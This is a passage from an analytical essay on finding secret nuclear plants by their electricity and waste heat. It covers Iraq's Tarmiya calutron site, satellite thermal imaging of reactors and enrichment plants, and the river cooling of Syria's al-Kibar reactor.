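The size of that outlet depends on the plant's electrical load, which is uncertain. By Zhang and von Hippel's rules, 175 MW of heat would warm 2.8 cubic metres of river water a second by 15 °C, or evaporate nearly 6,000 tonnes of water a day in cooling towers. An analyst could expect to see a large intake and outfall if the plant used river cooling, or a row of towers if it used evaporation. If the plant used only 6 to 9 MW, it would need no more than about 0.15 cubic metres of river water a second, or some 300 tonnes of evaporation a day, which would not look unusual for a factory. At either load,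 the Tigris would quickly have diluted the warm water, since it carries hundreds of cubic metres a second past Baghdad.

Before the war there was much less heat to find. At the capacity per separator in the table, the eight machines running at Tarmiya in late 1990 could have drawn at most about 15 MW. Iraq told the IAEA that they averaged 15 per cent efficiency. If operators kept the magnets and pumps on between runs, the heat would not have fallen in the same proportion, but it would still have been less than a tenth of the installed capacity. The heat also lasted less than a year, from the first separator's start in February 1990 to the bombing in January 1991. A search for warm water or warm roofs would have had a reasonable chance of success only after Iraq installed most of the separators, which its schedule put in 1992 and early 1993.

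Iraq made a greater effort to contain uranium particles. FAS reports that the plant for recovering uranium from used components triple-filtered its exhaust. IAEA inspectors presumed that the filters were meant both to save valuable enriched material and to stop the escape of traces that could reveal the isotopes. Such filters would have made environmental sampling outside the plant harder but had no effect on its heat.

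### From the first bombs to the magnets, January–July 1991

Before the war, IAEA inspectors knew only what they saw on their twice-yearly visits to the declared facilities at Tuwaitha. According to the IAEA, those facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site. The experimental separators were in building 80 on the same site, with a 7.4 MW power supply, but routine inspections covered declared nuclear material, not every building. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection, but Davis and Kay write that it had never done so anywhere and that no treaty member had ever asked for one in Iraq.

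Tarmiya first attracted attention for reasons unrelated to its power supply. During the Gulf War, coalition analysts listed it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Early in the war, an American aircraft bound for another target hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. This convinced the coalition that the site was important, and heavy air raids destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. Iraq had built Ash Sharqat in case it lost Tarmiya, but using the same drawings may have made the second plant easier to recognise.

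After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to declare its weapons-related nuclear material and equipment and gave the IAEA the task of inspecting them. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the agency had to assemble a team almost immediately and without a budget for it. Iraq's declaration of 27 April dealt mainly with Tuwaitha.

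The first team reached Tarmiya on 20 May. Four of the five major buildings had clearly never contained process equipment, and the inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles. But they noticed that some buildings had an exceptionally large power supply and others were equipped for large-scale chemical processing, which was an unusual combination. At Tuwaitha they found that building 80, which Iraq had declared as a physics laboratory, had far more power and cooling than its declared work required.

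While the team was in Iraq, a man who said he was an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project fled the country. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to work out what the large sites were for. They do not give the date he left, so it is uncertain whether inspectors noticed Tarmiya's electrical capacity before they heard his account.

Iraq then tried to remove the evidence. At the end of May Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge of the weapons programmes, ordered officials to collect documents and equipment that showed violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of its report on the American-led search for weapons after the 2003 invasion. During May and early June, observers saw workers near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large discs that looked like magnet poles. Davis and Kay do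 not identify the observers, but they say elsewhere that the inspectors' target lists combined agents' reports with overhead images.

A second team arrived on 22 June. By then Iraq had razed building 80 and removed even its reinforced concrete floor. At Al Hamath, a newly designated site beside Tuwaitha, inspectors found two empty halls with more than 1 MW of electrical capacity and a sizeable system for purifying and cooling water. An Iraqi officer said the site was a truck maintenance depot, and officials later said it was a machine shop. The inspectors thought neither activity would need so much power or cooling. One of the overhead cranes was also strongly magnetised, and they concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

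The team returned to Tarmiya on 24 June. Iraqi officials said that building 33 had made transformers, which might have explained the electrical equipment, but the building had none of the metalworking or coil-winding capacity that a transformer factory needs. The inspectors concluded that Tarmiya was a calutron plant. In their report, they based this conclusion on the layout of buildings 33 and 245 and their unusual electrical and cooling equipment, with the chemical buildings as supporting evidence.

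They still had not found a separator. On 23 June Iraqi guards refused to let them into a military site at Abu Ghraib where they had photographed crates through the fence. When they got in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military transport compound near Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the rear of the compound. Others drove around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load of magnet poles, coils and vacuum chambers while Iraqi security men shot at them. In July, confronted with this evidence, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. Inspectors later had workers break up a concrete slab that Iraq had poured over part of the separator installation in building 33.

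FAS attributes the identification to the movement of the magnets, while Davis and Kay stress the defector and the IAEA's report emphasises the buildings. The inspectors who made the identification on 24 June had probably heard the defector's account, so they may already have been thinking of calutrons when they looked at the transformers. On its own, the electrical capacity undermined Iraq's cover stories and directed attention to particular buildings. The photographs of the magnets then provided the evidence that Iraq could not explain away.

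The capacity was a poor guide to what the plant had done. The second team concluded from the condition of the buildings that Tarmiya had never operated and was still six to 18 months from starting. It also estimated that building 33 had room for about 100 separators, but Iraq had planned 70, and eight had been running there during 1990.

### Did the buried line keep the plant secret?

According to Albright, Iraq buried the power lines to hide Tarmiya's electricity use, and outside analysts did not identify the plant before the war. They had noticed the site, though, and it was already on a list of possible weapons plants when the first rockets hit it. The burial may have mainly affected what they thought the site was. They guessed a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, neither of which would need an unusual power line, so both guesses were sensible if they saw a large secret plant with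 no heavy power supply. Visible lines for 150 MW would have made both much less likely. Davis and Kay do not explain how analysts reached their guesses, so this effect is plausible but unproven.

There is better evidence that people missed the plant because they did not expect calutrons. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider them a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Even after inspectors had begun to understand the method's role, some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had invested so heavily in it. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) traces this attitude to the 1950s, when the United States published its calutron designs in the belief that no country would use them to make large amounts of bomb material. Anyone who believed this would have had no reason to search Iraq's grid for a load of 100 MW or more.

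In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked detailed questions about a large magnet. André Gsponer, a physicist who worked on the same experiment, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how he mentioned Iraq in a paper for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty but failed to interest disarmament specialists. Erkman and colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the programme and let it continue because it was politically useful. Gsponer and Hurni point out that President George H. W. Bush named Iraq's "nuclear bomb potential" as a target within hours of the first air attacks.

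That statement shows that Washington believed Iraq had a weapons programme, not that it knew about the calutrons. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Iraq's centrifuge work was known before 1991, which would be enough to explain Bush's remark. Gsponer guessed correctly, but his evidence was thin. The physicist responsible for the magnet saw nothing special in the visit, and Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design.

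Iraq's purchases may have offered a better chance of discovery. Six European companies supplied more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the programme's magnets. An Iraqi state company and a European firm placed orders with the same foundry at about the same time, and the two orders included pieces with identical specifications. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have alerted intelligence agencies.

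So few separators were running in 1990 that power and heat would have been weak evidence even for someone looking for calutrons. By 1993 the full plant might have drawn well over 100 MW, and the distant substation and cooling equipment would then have been hard to explain. At 10 MW it could have passed for an ordinary factory, with or without a buried line. Albright estimates that a smaller plant, with about a third of Tarmiya's separators and low-enriched uranium as feed, would have been enough for roughly one bomb a year, and that careful planners could have made it difficult to find without intrusive inspections. Even with building 33's electrical capacity per machine, such a plant would have needed a supply of less than 60 MW.

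## 2000–2026: measuring a plant's heat from orbit

A satellite can record a plant's heat without access to the country's grid, buildings or paperwork. In the 1990s civilian researchers began testing how much they could learn this way, mostly about plants whose location they already knew. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced that they no longer made plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, and governments were discussing a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty that would ban such production. Zhang and von Hippel wanted to know how far outsiders could confirm the shutdowns from commercial satellite images before any treaty inspections began. Confirming a shutdown is easier than finding an unknown plant, because the analyst knows where to look and what the site looked like when it was running.

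### What a thermal pixel records

Thermal infrared sensors observe at wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometres, because surfaces below about 100 °C radiate mainly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometres and the atmosphere lets much of the radiation in this range through. These wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light, so a thermal camera needs an aperture 20 times wider to show the same detail from the same height. A satellite that shows 1 m detail in visible light would show only about 20 m detail in thermal infrared with the same optics.

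A thermal sensor divides the ground into square pixels and records one value for each. Zhang and von Hippel considered three civilian instruments. Landsat 5, an American satellite launched in 1984, had thermal pixels 120 m wide, and Landsat 7, launched in 1999, had 60 m pixels. ASTER, on a US-Japanese mission launched later that year, had 90 m pixels. The Landsats could detect temperature differences between surfaces as small as 0.5 to 1 °C, and ASTER could detect differences as small as 0.2 °C. Measuring absolute temperatures requires corrections for the atmosphere, so analysts usually compare a building with the ground around it.

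If a warm object is smaller than a pixel, the sensor averages it with its surroundings. An object that is 10 °C warmer than the ground but fills only a tenth of the pixel raises the recorded temperature by 1 °C. The object is therefore detectable if

A × (T − Tb) ≥ Ap × ΔTth

where A is the object's area, T its temperature, Tb the temperature of the background, Ap the area of the pixel and ΔTth the sensor's temperature sensitivity.

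Zhang and von Hippel applied this to the cooling towers of two plutonium-production reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia. In a declassified American spy satellite photograph from 1971, some of the towers have vapour only inside their tops, so they took the top of a single tower, about 30 m across or roughly 700 m² in area, as the warm object. They calculated that on a day at 20 °C with 50 per cent humidity, air would leave the tower 14.5 °C warmer than it entered. Multiplying the area by this temperature difference gives about 10,000 m²·°C. The value needed for detection is 1,800 to 3,600 for Landsat 7 and about 1,600 for ASTER, so both should detect the tower easily. For Landsat 5 it is 7,200 to 14,400, which makes detection uncertain.

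An earlier experiment fits this result. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, obtained Landsat 5 images of the 60 MWt research reactor at Brookhaven in New York State from a day when it was running and a day when it was not. The images showed no convincing difference, although the reactor had twice the power needed to make one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

The condition also assumes that the object and the ground have the same emissivity, meaning that they radiate equally well at the same temperature. Emissivity ranges from about 0.85 to 1 for most non-metallic surfaces, and a difference of only 1.3 per cent has the same effect on the sensor's reading as a difference of 1 °C. A roof can therefore seem warm or cold because of its material. Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing images from a still day and a windy one, since wind reduces a real temperature difference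 but does not change emissivity.

### Towers, ponds and warm water

A working wet cooling tower can show up in visible light as well as in thermal infrared. The air inside is nearly saturated, so as it rises and cools, its vapour condenses into droplets. These droplets radiate within the atmospheric window, whereas invisible vapour and dry air hardly do. Thermal sensors therefore detect a plume only where it would be visible to the eye, but they can also do so at night and against snow. The plumes from the diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, were visible even in a Landsat 5 image with 30 m pixels.

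The length of a plume depends on the weather. For a Tomsk-7 tower at 20 °C and 80 per cent humidity, Zhang and von Hippel calculated a visible plume of 50 m in turbulent air and 500 m in very stable air. At 50 per cent humidity, the range was 20 to 200 m. Israel's Dimona reactor may produce almost no plume in the desert air, and Zhang and von Hippel thought a shutdown there would be hard to verify. At Pakistan's Khushab reactor, a February 2000 image with 1 m detail barely showed vapour over some of the tower's vents, but that was enough to confirm the reactor was running.

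A reactor cooled by a pond has to spread its heat over a large area of water. The pond's surface loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than it would be without the reactor. Adding up this loss as the water cools on its way from the outlet to the intake gives the area needed for each megawatt:

A / P = ln(r) / (K × ΔT), where r = (Td − Te) / (Ti − Te)

Td is the temperature of the discharged water, Ti the temperature at the intake, Te the pond's natural temperature and ΔT the difference between Td and Ti. K is the rate at which the surface loses heat, typically 20 to 40 MW per square kilometre for each degree. Zhang and von Hippel use the Chernobyl power station's pond as an example, with Td at 35 °C, Ti at 25 °C and Te at 20 °C. r is then 3, and if K is 30, the pond needs an area of 3.7 square kilometres per 1,000 MWt.

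Chernobyl's four reactors could release about 8,000 MWt of waste heat, which by this formula needs a pond of about 29 square kilometres. Zhang and von Hippel give about 20, which they found roughly consistent with the satellite image. Raising K to 40 lowers the result to 22, so the formula is a rough guide to size. Landsat 5 recorded the pond's surface temperatures on 22 April 1986 and on 8 May, after the accident had stopped the reactors, so analysts had images of the pond with and without the reactors' heat.

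The formula also shows that cooling ponds are easy to detect even at small reactors. Under the Chernobyl assumptions, a 30 MWt reactor's pond would cover about eight Landsat 5 pixels, and its surface would average about 9 °C warmer than its natural temperature, far above the sensor's detection threshold.

Water discharged into a lake or river also leaves a warm plume, unless a large flow dilutes it. Bhupendra Jasani, a British specialist in satellite monitoring, and a colleague found one in Landsat 5 images of Lake Kyzyltash, beside the Soviet plutonium complex at Ozersk. In August 1987 the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In May 1993 it was larger and the difference reached 15 °C, although all five plutonium-production reactors there had reportedly shut down by the end of 1990. Zhang and von Hippel presume that the heat came from reactors making tritium, a hydrogen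 isotope used in nuclear weapons. An analyst with only the images could have concluded that plutonium production had increased.

When the type of reactor is known, heat can indicate its operating power as well as whether it is on. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), researchers have used satellite and aerial images of warm water and cooling towers to tell whether reactors were running, and have correlated the heat with operating power.

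### The roofs of diffusion plants

Gaseous diffusion plants have very hot halls and some of the largest roofs in the world. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether Landsat 5 could show that the Portsmouth plant was running. The plant typically drew about 1,000 MWe, and its three process buildings each covered 11 to 13 hectares, equal to eight or nine thermal pixels.

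Bernstein, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, found about 200 images of the site from 1988 to 1998 in an online archive. He removed those that were too cloudy, had corrupted data or lacked a preview, which left 50, about five a year. He chose one from February 1991, when the plant was making weapon-grade uranium, and one from March 1994. By then it made only low-enriched uranium, and operators had shut down 85 to 90 per cent of the stages in one building, X-326.

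To estimate how warm the roofs should be, Bernstein set the heat passing through the roof equal to the heat lost to the air and sky. He assumed 10 cm of roofing and a temperature of 60 °C under the ceiling. With the outside air at 4 °C, the roof would be 14 °C warmer. The difference would fall to 11 °C with the air at 15 °C, and to 6 °C on a very hot day at 35 °C. He took a difference of 10 to 15 °C as typical for most of the year.

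This calculation leaves out sun and wind, and both effects are as large as the signal. Bernstein estimated that sunshine can add another 10 to 15 °C and that a steady wind of 6.7 metres a second can lower roof temperatures by about 15 °C. The satellite passed over at about 9:45 a.m., after the sun had begun warming the roofs. The roofs measured 11 to 12 °C above the image average on the breezy day in 1991 and 18 to 22 °C above it on the calm day in 1994. With sunshine included, his model gave a roof temperature of 23 °C for 1994, and the measured range was 22 to 26 °C. He called the agreement fortuitous because he had to assume how much sunlight the roof absorbed.

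The buildings stood out clearly in both images, and Bernstein concluded that, in clear weather and for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell that a large diffusion plant was running. But both images showed a working plant, and he had none of Portsmouth shut down. He acknowledged that in sunshine a completely idle building would also look much warmer than the ground. Images taken at night or in the early morning would have been a better test.

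Bernstein also checked whether the partial shutdown of X-326 was visible. It was 0.6 °C cooler than X-333, the hottest building, in 1991 and 4 °C cooler in 1994, as an analyst would expect with most of X-326's equipment off. But the image supplier's smoothing of the data could account for about 2 °C of the difference, and a 5 per cent change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2 to 3 °C. He considered the result suggestive but not proof.

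He concluded that thermal imagery could not be used alone for verification, even at very large plants, partly because an operator could deliberately alter roof temperatures. But it could help to trigger an inspection, prepare inspectors for a visit or reduce how often they needed to go. Cloud was less of a problem for this purpose because restarting part of a diffusion plant takes months, so five to ten clear images a year should be enough to detect it. Only five plants in the world were large enough for the method to be immediately useful.

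One of the five was China's plant at Lanzhou, on the Yellow River. At its final capacity of about 300,000 SWU a year, it would have drawn about 86 MWe. Zhang and von Hippel measured the main building at about 600 by 60 m. It was half as wide as a Landsat 5 pixel, so the sensor would have averaged it with the cooler ground on either side. They estimated that this made detection two to four times harder.

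A Landsat 5 thermal image from 3 February 1989 showed no sign of the building. The plant may have been off, since China had reportedly stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987, or it may have been producing reactor fuel and giving off too little heat for the sensor to detect. An image from February 2000 with 1 m detail showed 16 cooling towers without vapour, while a nearby coal-fired plant was giving off plumes. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the enrichment plant was not running.

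In 2015, Catherine Dill, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, drew a more confident conclusion about the second Chinese plant, at Jinkouhe in the mountains of Sichuan. She examined a free thermal image from Landsat 8, a newer satellite with 100 m pixels. Her Arms Control Wonk article, *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!*, describes two long rectangles that were warmer than their surroundings and matched the diffusion halls. Dill thought the plant was probably still running, though some analysts had assumed it had closed. She based this partly on local press accounts that Hui Zhang had found. She also saw no construction or extra traffic that would suggest China had converted the plant to centrifuges.

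Her evidence was weaker than Bernstein's. She had not yet worked out how to convert the image into temperatures, and the post has no night image or comparison with an idle building of similar size. Landsat 8 passes over in mid-morning, at 10:12 local time in a solar-panel study by HAQAST (2026), a NASA research team. Large sunlit halls could look warm at that hour even with nothing running inside. Her conclusion therefore depends more on the press accounts and the lack of building work than on the warm roofs.

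### Why centrifuge halls don't stand out

Jasani and colleagues tried the same method on centrifuge plants. In Landsat 5 images taken on 19 July 1992, they found no convincing thermal signature at the enrichment plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and nearby Gronau in Germany. They thought the plants might have been off, but considered it more likely that the roofs were too cool to register.

The first Almelo plant was about 120 m square, the size of one pixel, and had a capacity of 200,000 SWU a year. At 100 to 300 kWh per SWU, it would release 2.3 to 6.8 MW, or 150 to 460 watts per square metre of floor. The sensor could detect a rise of 3 to 6 watts per square metre in the heat a surface radiated, so judging by power alone, the plant should have been visible.

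Bernstein's roof calculation suggests why a centrifuge hall can be hard to detect by its heat. The roof's temperature depends on how hot the air is under the ceiling, and chilled air keeps the hall cool. If the air inside were 25 °C instead of 60 °C, the same roof would be only about 5 °C warmer than outside air at 4 °C, like the roof of any ordinary heated building. On a summer day at 25 °C, it would be no warmer than the air outside.

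Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta was smaller still. Zhang and von Hippel scaled down from Almelo and estimated that its 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year would fit into 650 to 1,100 square metres, which is 5 to 10 per cent of a Landsat 5 pixel and at most about a third of a Landsat 7 pixel. A 1,000 square metre roof would have to be at least 7 °C warmer than its surroundings for Landsat 5 to detect it, but only about 2 °C warmer for Landsat 7 or ASTER. Sunshine alone can produce a 2 °C difference, so detecting one would have been weak evidence that the plant was running. Zhang and von Hippel thought 20 m pixels would be feasible, but warned that a signal from a single pixel would be much less convincing than the images of Portsmouth. An operator could also stop and restart the centrifuges between satellite passes.

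The longest published test on a centrifuge plant comes from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, a 2024 study by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used 29 images from the twin satellites Landsat 8 and 9, covering each month from January 2022 to March 2024. The analysts converted the images to surface temperatures and scaled them to remove seasonal differences.

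Beyond Parallel found a strong thermal pattern at the centrifuge plant in 12 months and a weak one or none in 14. A United Nations panel of experts judged that the plant had run continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Over those 25 months, the images showed a strong pattern in only 11. All eight of the December, January and February images in the study were weak, although a heated building should stand out most in cold air. The strong patterns probably came more from sunlight on the plant's dark, closely spaced roofs than from the centrifuges. Because the plant never stopped during those two years, the study could not show how it would have looked when idle.

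The reactors at Yongbyon shut down at times, which made a better test possible. The analysts found no strong heat pattern while a reactor was off, so a warm image was useful evidence that one was running. A cold image proved little, because the images sometimes missed a running reactor.

Weather further reduces the number of usable images. *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, drew on 19 Landsat 7 images taken between September 2016 and June 2017. Seven were too cloudy to analyse, and there were no usable images from November and no night images.

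### Smaller pixels after 2018

Free thermal images have improved less than one might expect from the newer satellites. Landsat 8 and 9 have coarser thermal pixels than Landsat 7 had, although together they pass over every eight days instead of every 16. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station since June 2018, has 70 m pixels, according to *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection and block-diagonal Gaussian process* (2026).

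The large change came from a private British company, SatVu, which launched HotSat-1 in June 2023. The satellite worked until that December (European Space Agency, *About HotSat-1*). HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026 (SlashGear, *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*) and began commercial service in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). SatVu gives HotSat-2's resolution as 3.5 m. Other companies have similar plans. Hydrosat, for example, is developing high-resolution thermal imaging for governments (Faleti, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*, 2026).

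For each sensor, the table applies the sub-pixel condition and Bernstein's rough rule that an analyst needs about ten pixels on a building to recognise a working plant. The last three rows assume a sensitivity of 0.5 °C to show the effect of pixel size alone.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Temperature sensitivity | Smallest detectable A × (T − Tb) | Roof that fills ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 7,200–14,400 m²·°C | 14 hectares |
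| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 1,800–3,600 m²·°C | 3.6 hectares |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 1,600 m²·°C | 8 hectares |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.5 °C (assumed) | 5,000 m²·°C | 10 hectares |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 0.5 °C (assumed) | 2,500 m²·°C | 5 hectares |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m (company figure) | 0.5 °C (assumed) | 6 m²·°C | 120 square metres |

On these figures, a building the size of Kahuta would fill 50 to 90 pixels instead of a fraction of one. An analyst could distinguish the rooftop coolers from the roof and see whether individual units were warm. Night images would also avoid direct sunshine, the largest source of confusion at Portsmouth and probably at Yongbyon, although surfaces heated during the day cool at different rates after dark.

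Most of the evidence that HotSat images can do this comes from SatVu. Its *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* (2025) describes three images of the Al Zour oil refinery in Kuwait, where a fire broke out on 16 November 2023. The first, from 4 November, showed normal heat, and the second, from the day after the fire, showed less, especially in the damaged section. By 30 November most of the refinery was warm again, but one unit was still cold. The sequence is plausible and the fire is known from other sources, but a refinery has furnaces and flares far hotter than anything in a centrifuge hall.

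SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, says in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that the company's cameras are 30 times more powerful than Landsat's. That figure is about the ratio of the pixel widths and doesn't measure how small a temperature difference the cameras can register. The article also says that SatVu's images of Yongbyon showed increased activity as the reactors took cooling water from the river, but it gives no temperatures or independent check.

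Some outside scrutiny has begun. SatVu (2024) announced that the European Space Agency had opened the HotSat-1 archive to researchers as a step towards approving the data. McMillan (2026) told an international working group on satellite calibration in April that SatVu had worked out the uncertainty of each HotSat-1 pixel, but had not yet included the effect of the atmosphere or published the uncertainties in a product. Analysts need exact temperatures to compare images from different days, as Beyond Parallel did at Yongbyon, but not to compare neighbouring roofs.

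Independent research on finding factories by their heat has not yet filled the gap. *FusionNet* (2025) tests a method for recognising cement plants in China, which are much hotter than enrichment plants. Even for these, the method relies on both the heat and its long-term effects on the surrounding land.

Even with smaller pixels, cloud, wind and differences in emissivity still affect thermal images, and a centrifuge hall still gives off little heat. The images can show that a cooler is running but not what it is cooling, so an analyst still needs a reason to look at that building. The operator's choices also affect what the images show. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reported that in the winter of 2025–26, Landsat 9 images showed one of Yongbyon's reactor buildings no warmer than its surroundings, while melted snow and ice along the riverbank showed that warm cooling water was still coming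 out.

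## 2001–2026: the river cooling of Syria's al-Kibar reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert beside the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Nineteen years later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that it had held an "almost completed" reactor of a kind well suited to making bomb material, according to Zappei and Colborne's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The reactor had never run, so it had produced no heat for thermal images to show. The only signs of its power and cooling were a pump house on the riverbank, buried pipes and buried electrical equipment, which Syria had built for later use. Syria had disguised the building and razed its remains within weeks of the raid, and maintained that it was a military installation with no nuclear purpose. The water system survived, and specialists argued for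 years about what it was for.

### From the core to the river

The reactor resembled the one at Yongbyon that made North Korea's plutonium. In a reactor of this type, rods of natural uranium metal sit in channels that run through a large stack of graphite blocks. Blowers push carbon dioxide through the channels, and the gas carries heat from the rods to heat exchangers, where it warms water through metal walls. The gas then returns to the core. This closed gas loop is the primary circuit. The water flows in a secondary circuit, which has to release the heat to the surroundings.

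In *Syria's Short Stack* (2008), the physicist James Acton describes the two structures that stand out at Yongbyon: a tall, thin stack that vents carbon dioxide from the primary circuit, and a shorter, much thicker cooling tower for the secondary circuit. Neither was visible at al-Kibar. Acton pointed out that a reactor does not need a cooling tower if it stands beside a river large enough to take the hot water.

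Syria had chosen river cooling, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Pumps on the riverbank and in a second pump house on the site could send water from the Euphrates to the building. Another pipe ran from the building back to the river and ended downstream of the intake, so that the pumps would not draw the warmed water back in.

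The IAEA put the reactor's power at 25 MWt or higher. At 25 MWt it could have made about 8 kg of plutonium a year, or one significant quantity. The agency had information that Syria had not designed it to generate electricity, so essentially all of the heat would have gone into the river.

Scaling Zhang and von Hippel's figures down to 25 MWt shows what each way of releasing the heat would have required.

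| Cooling method | Requirement for 25 MWt | What an image could show |
|---|---|---|
| River, once through | 0.4 m³ of water a second, warmed by 15 °C | A pump house and an outfall |
| Cooling pond | About 0.09 km², or 300 m by 300 m | A warm artificial lake |
| Wet cooling tower | Evaporation of about 830 tonnes of water a day | A tower, often with a plume |

Because the reactor used river water, Syria did not need a cooling tower like Yongbyon's or a nine-hectare pond in the desert, the two most conspicuous options. At 2 metres a second, a pipe about half a metre across carries 0.4 cubic metres of water a second, and workers can lay a pipe that size in an ordinary trench.

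The Euphrates would also have diluted the heat very thoroughly. Turkey undertook in 1987 to let a yearly average of more than 500 cubic metres a second cross into Syria, and Syria later agreed to pass 58 per cent of what it received on to Iraq. Al-Kibar lies between the two borders, so 290 to 500 cubic metres a second is a reasonable range for an average year. Once the warm water has mixed completely into a river flowing at Q cubic metres a second, it raises the temperature by

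ΔT = (0.4 × 15) / Q

The temperature rise comes to about 0.01 °C at a flow of 500 cubic metres a second and 0.02 °C at 290. Even in a severe drought, with 100 cubic metres a second in the river, it would be only 0.06 °C.

The warm water would have formed a narrow streak just below the outfall before it mixed with the river. If it spread through the top 2 m of a current moving at half a metre a second, each metre of river would contain (0.4 × 15) / (0.5 × 2), or 6 m²·°C, and a 60 m Landsat 7 pixel would contain 360 m²·°C, a fifth of the satellite's detection limit. A sensor with pixels a few metres wide might have detected the streak close to the pipe. But an analyst using the satellites available in 2007 would probably have found no warm plume, even with the reactor at full power.

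River cooling uses electricity for pumping. In the SIPRI paper *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (Kelley, 2015), Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA inspector, puts the riverside pump house about 60 m below the building. Raising 0.4 cubic metres of water a second to that height takes about 235 kW, or perhaps 350 kW at the motors with friction and pump losses. The gas blowers would also have needed power. A supply of that size is far smaller than Tarmiya's and would not have stood out on a map of the grid.

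### What gave the reactor away

Photographs taken inside the building provided the strongest early evidence. In October 2007 an official told the American broadcaster ABC News that they showed a big cylindrical structure with thick reinforced-concrete walls. ABC also reported that Israel had recruited a spy to take pictures inside the complex. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents in Vienna instead copied photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. The United States released pictures of the reactor vessel when it published its allegations in April 2008.

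Satellites could not easily have supplied the same evidence. North Korea follows an old Soviet practice of building the reactor vessel gradually on site, as Albright and Brannan (2007) explained in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*. Builders can therefore put the roof on early, because no crane has to lower a finished vessel through it. After that, an overhead image shows only a large box-shaped building and whatever connects it to the outside.

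In the weeks after the raid, neither Israel nor Syria explained what Israel had hit, and the story came out mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security. Albright's institute searched a commercial image of a long stretch of the Euphrates taken on 10 August 2007, less than a month before the attack. It found a square building, about 47 m on each side, 780 m from the river. On the bank directly west of the building was what appeared to be a pump station.

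Albright and Brannan suggested that the large building in the desert might house a reactor under construction and that the pump station might supply its cooling water. They estimated the reactor's power at 20 to 25 MWt because the building's outer walls were about as long as those of the Yongbyon reactor. The pump station may also have helped them find the site, since the official cited by ABC had mentioned a pump station, a secondary structure and trucks, all of which appear in the image.

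An older image on Google Earth shows the large building but neither the pump station nor the secondary structure. Albright and Brannan thought that without the pump station the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret. Syria built the pump station late in the project, so anyone monitoring the Euphrates for unexplained pumps would have had little warning. The valley also has many pumps for farms and towns. The pump station still left room for doubt in October 2007, when diplomats told the Associated Press that the IAEA's first look at commercial images had found no evidence of a nuclear installation, although they stressed that it was too early for a firm conclusion.

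Jeffrey Lewis, who founded the blog Arms Control Wonk, at first read the pump as evidence against the leaked story. Officials had described both a pump station and a North Korean design. In the blog's *More Syria Nonsense* (2007), he argued that the two descriptions could not both be right, because North Korea's reactors are cooled by gas and a reactor with a water pump could not be a copy of one. He thought the pump better fit a light-water reactor, or a heavy-water one like the reactor Iran was building at Arak.

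A reader pointed out the mistake, and Lewis added a correction in brackets saying that the pump could serve a secondary cooling tower like the one at Yongbyon. The reader was right that gas cools only the primary circuit, though at al-Kibar the water from the secondary circuit would have gone to the river. The correction removed Lewis's objection, but the pump was not evidence for a gas-cooled reactor in particular, because any reactor of that size would need cooling water. Identifying the reactor type required the photographs and the dimensions of the building.

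### The IAEA's case, 2008–2011

IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar in June 2008, nine months after the raid, and found the river pumps working. The reactor building was gone, so the water system was one of the few parts of the original site they could examine directly. They compared it with satellite images from before the attack.

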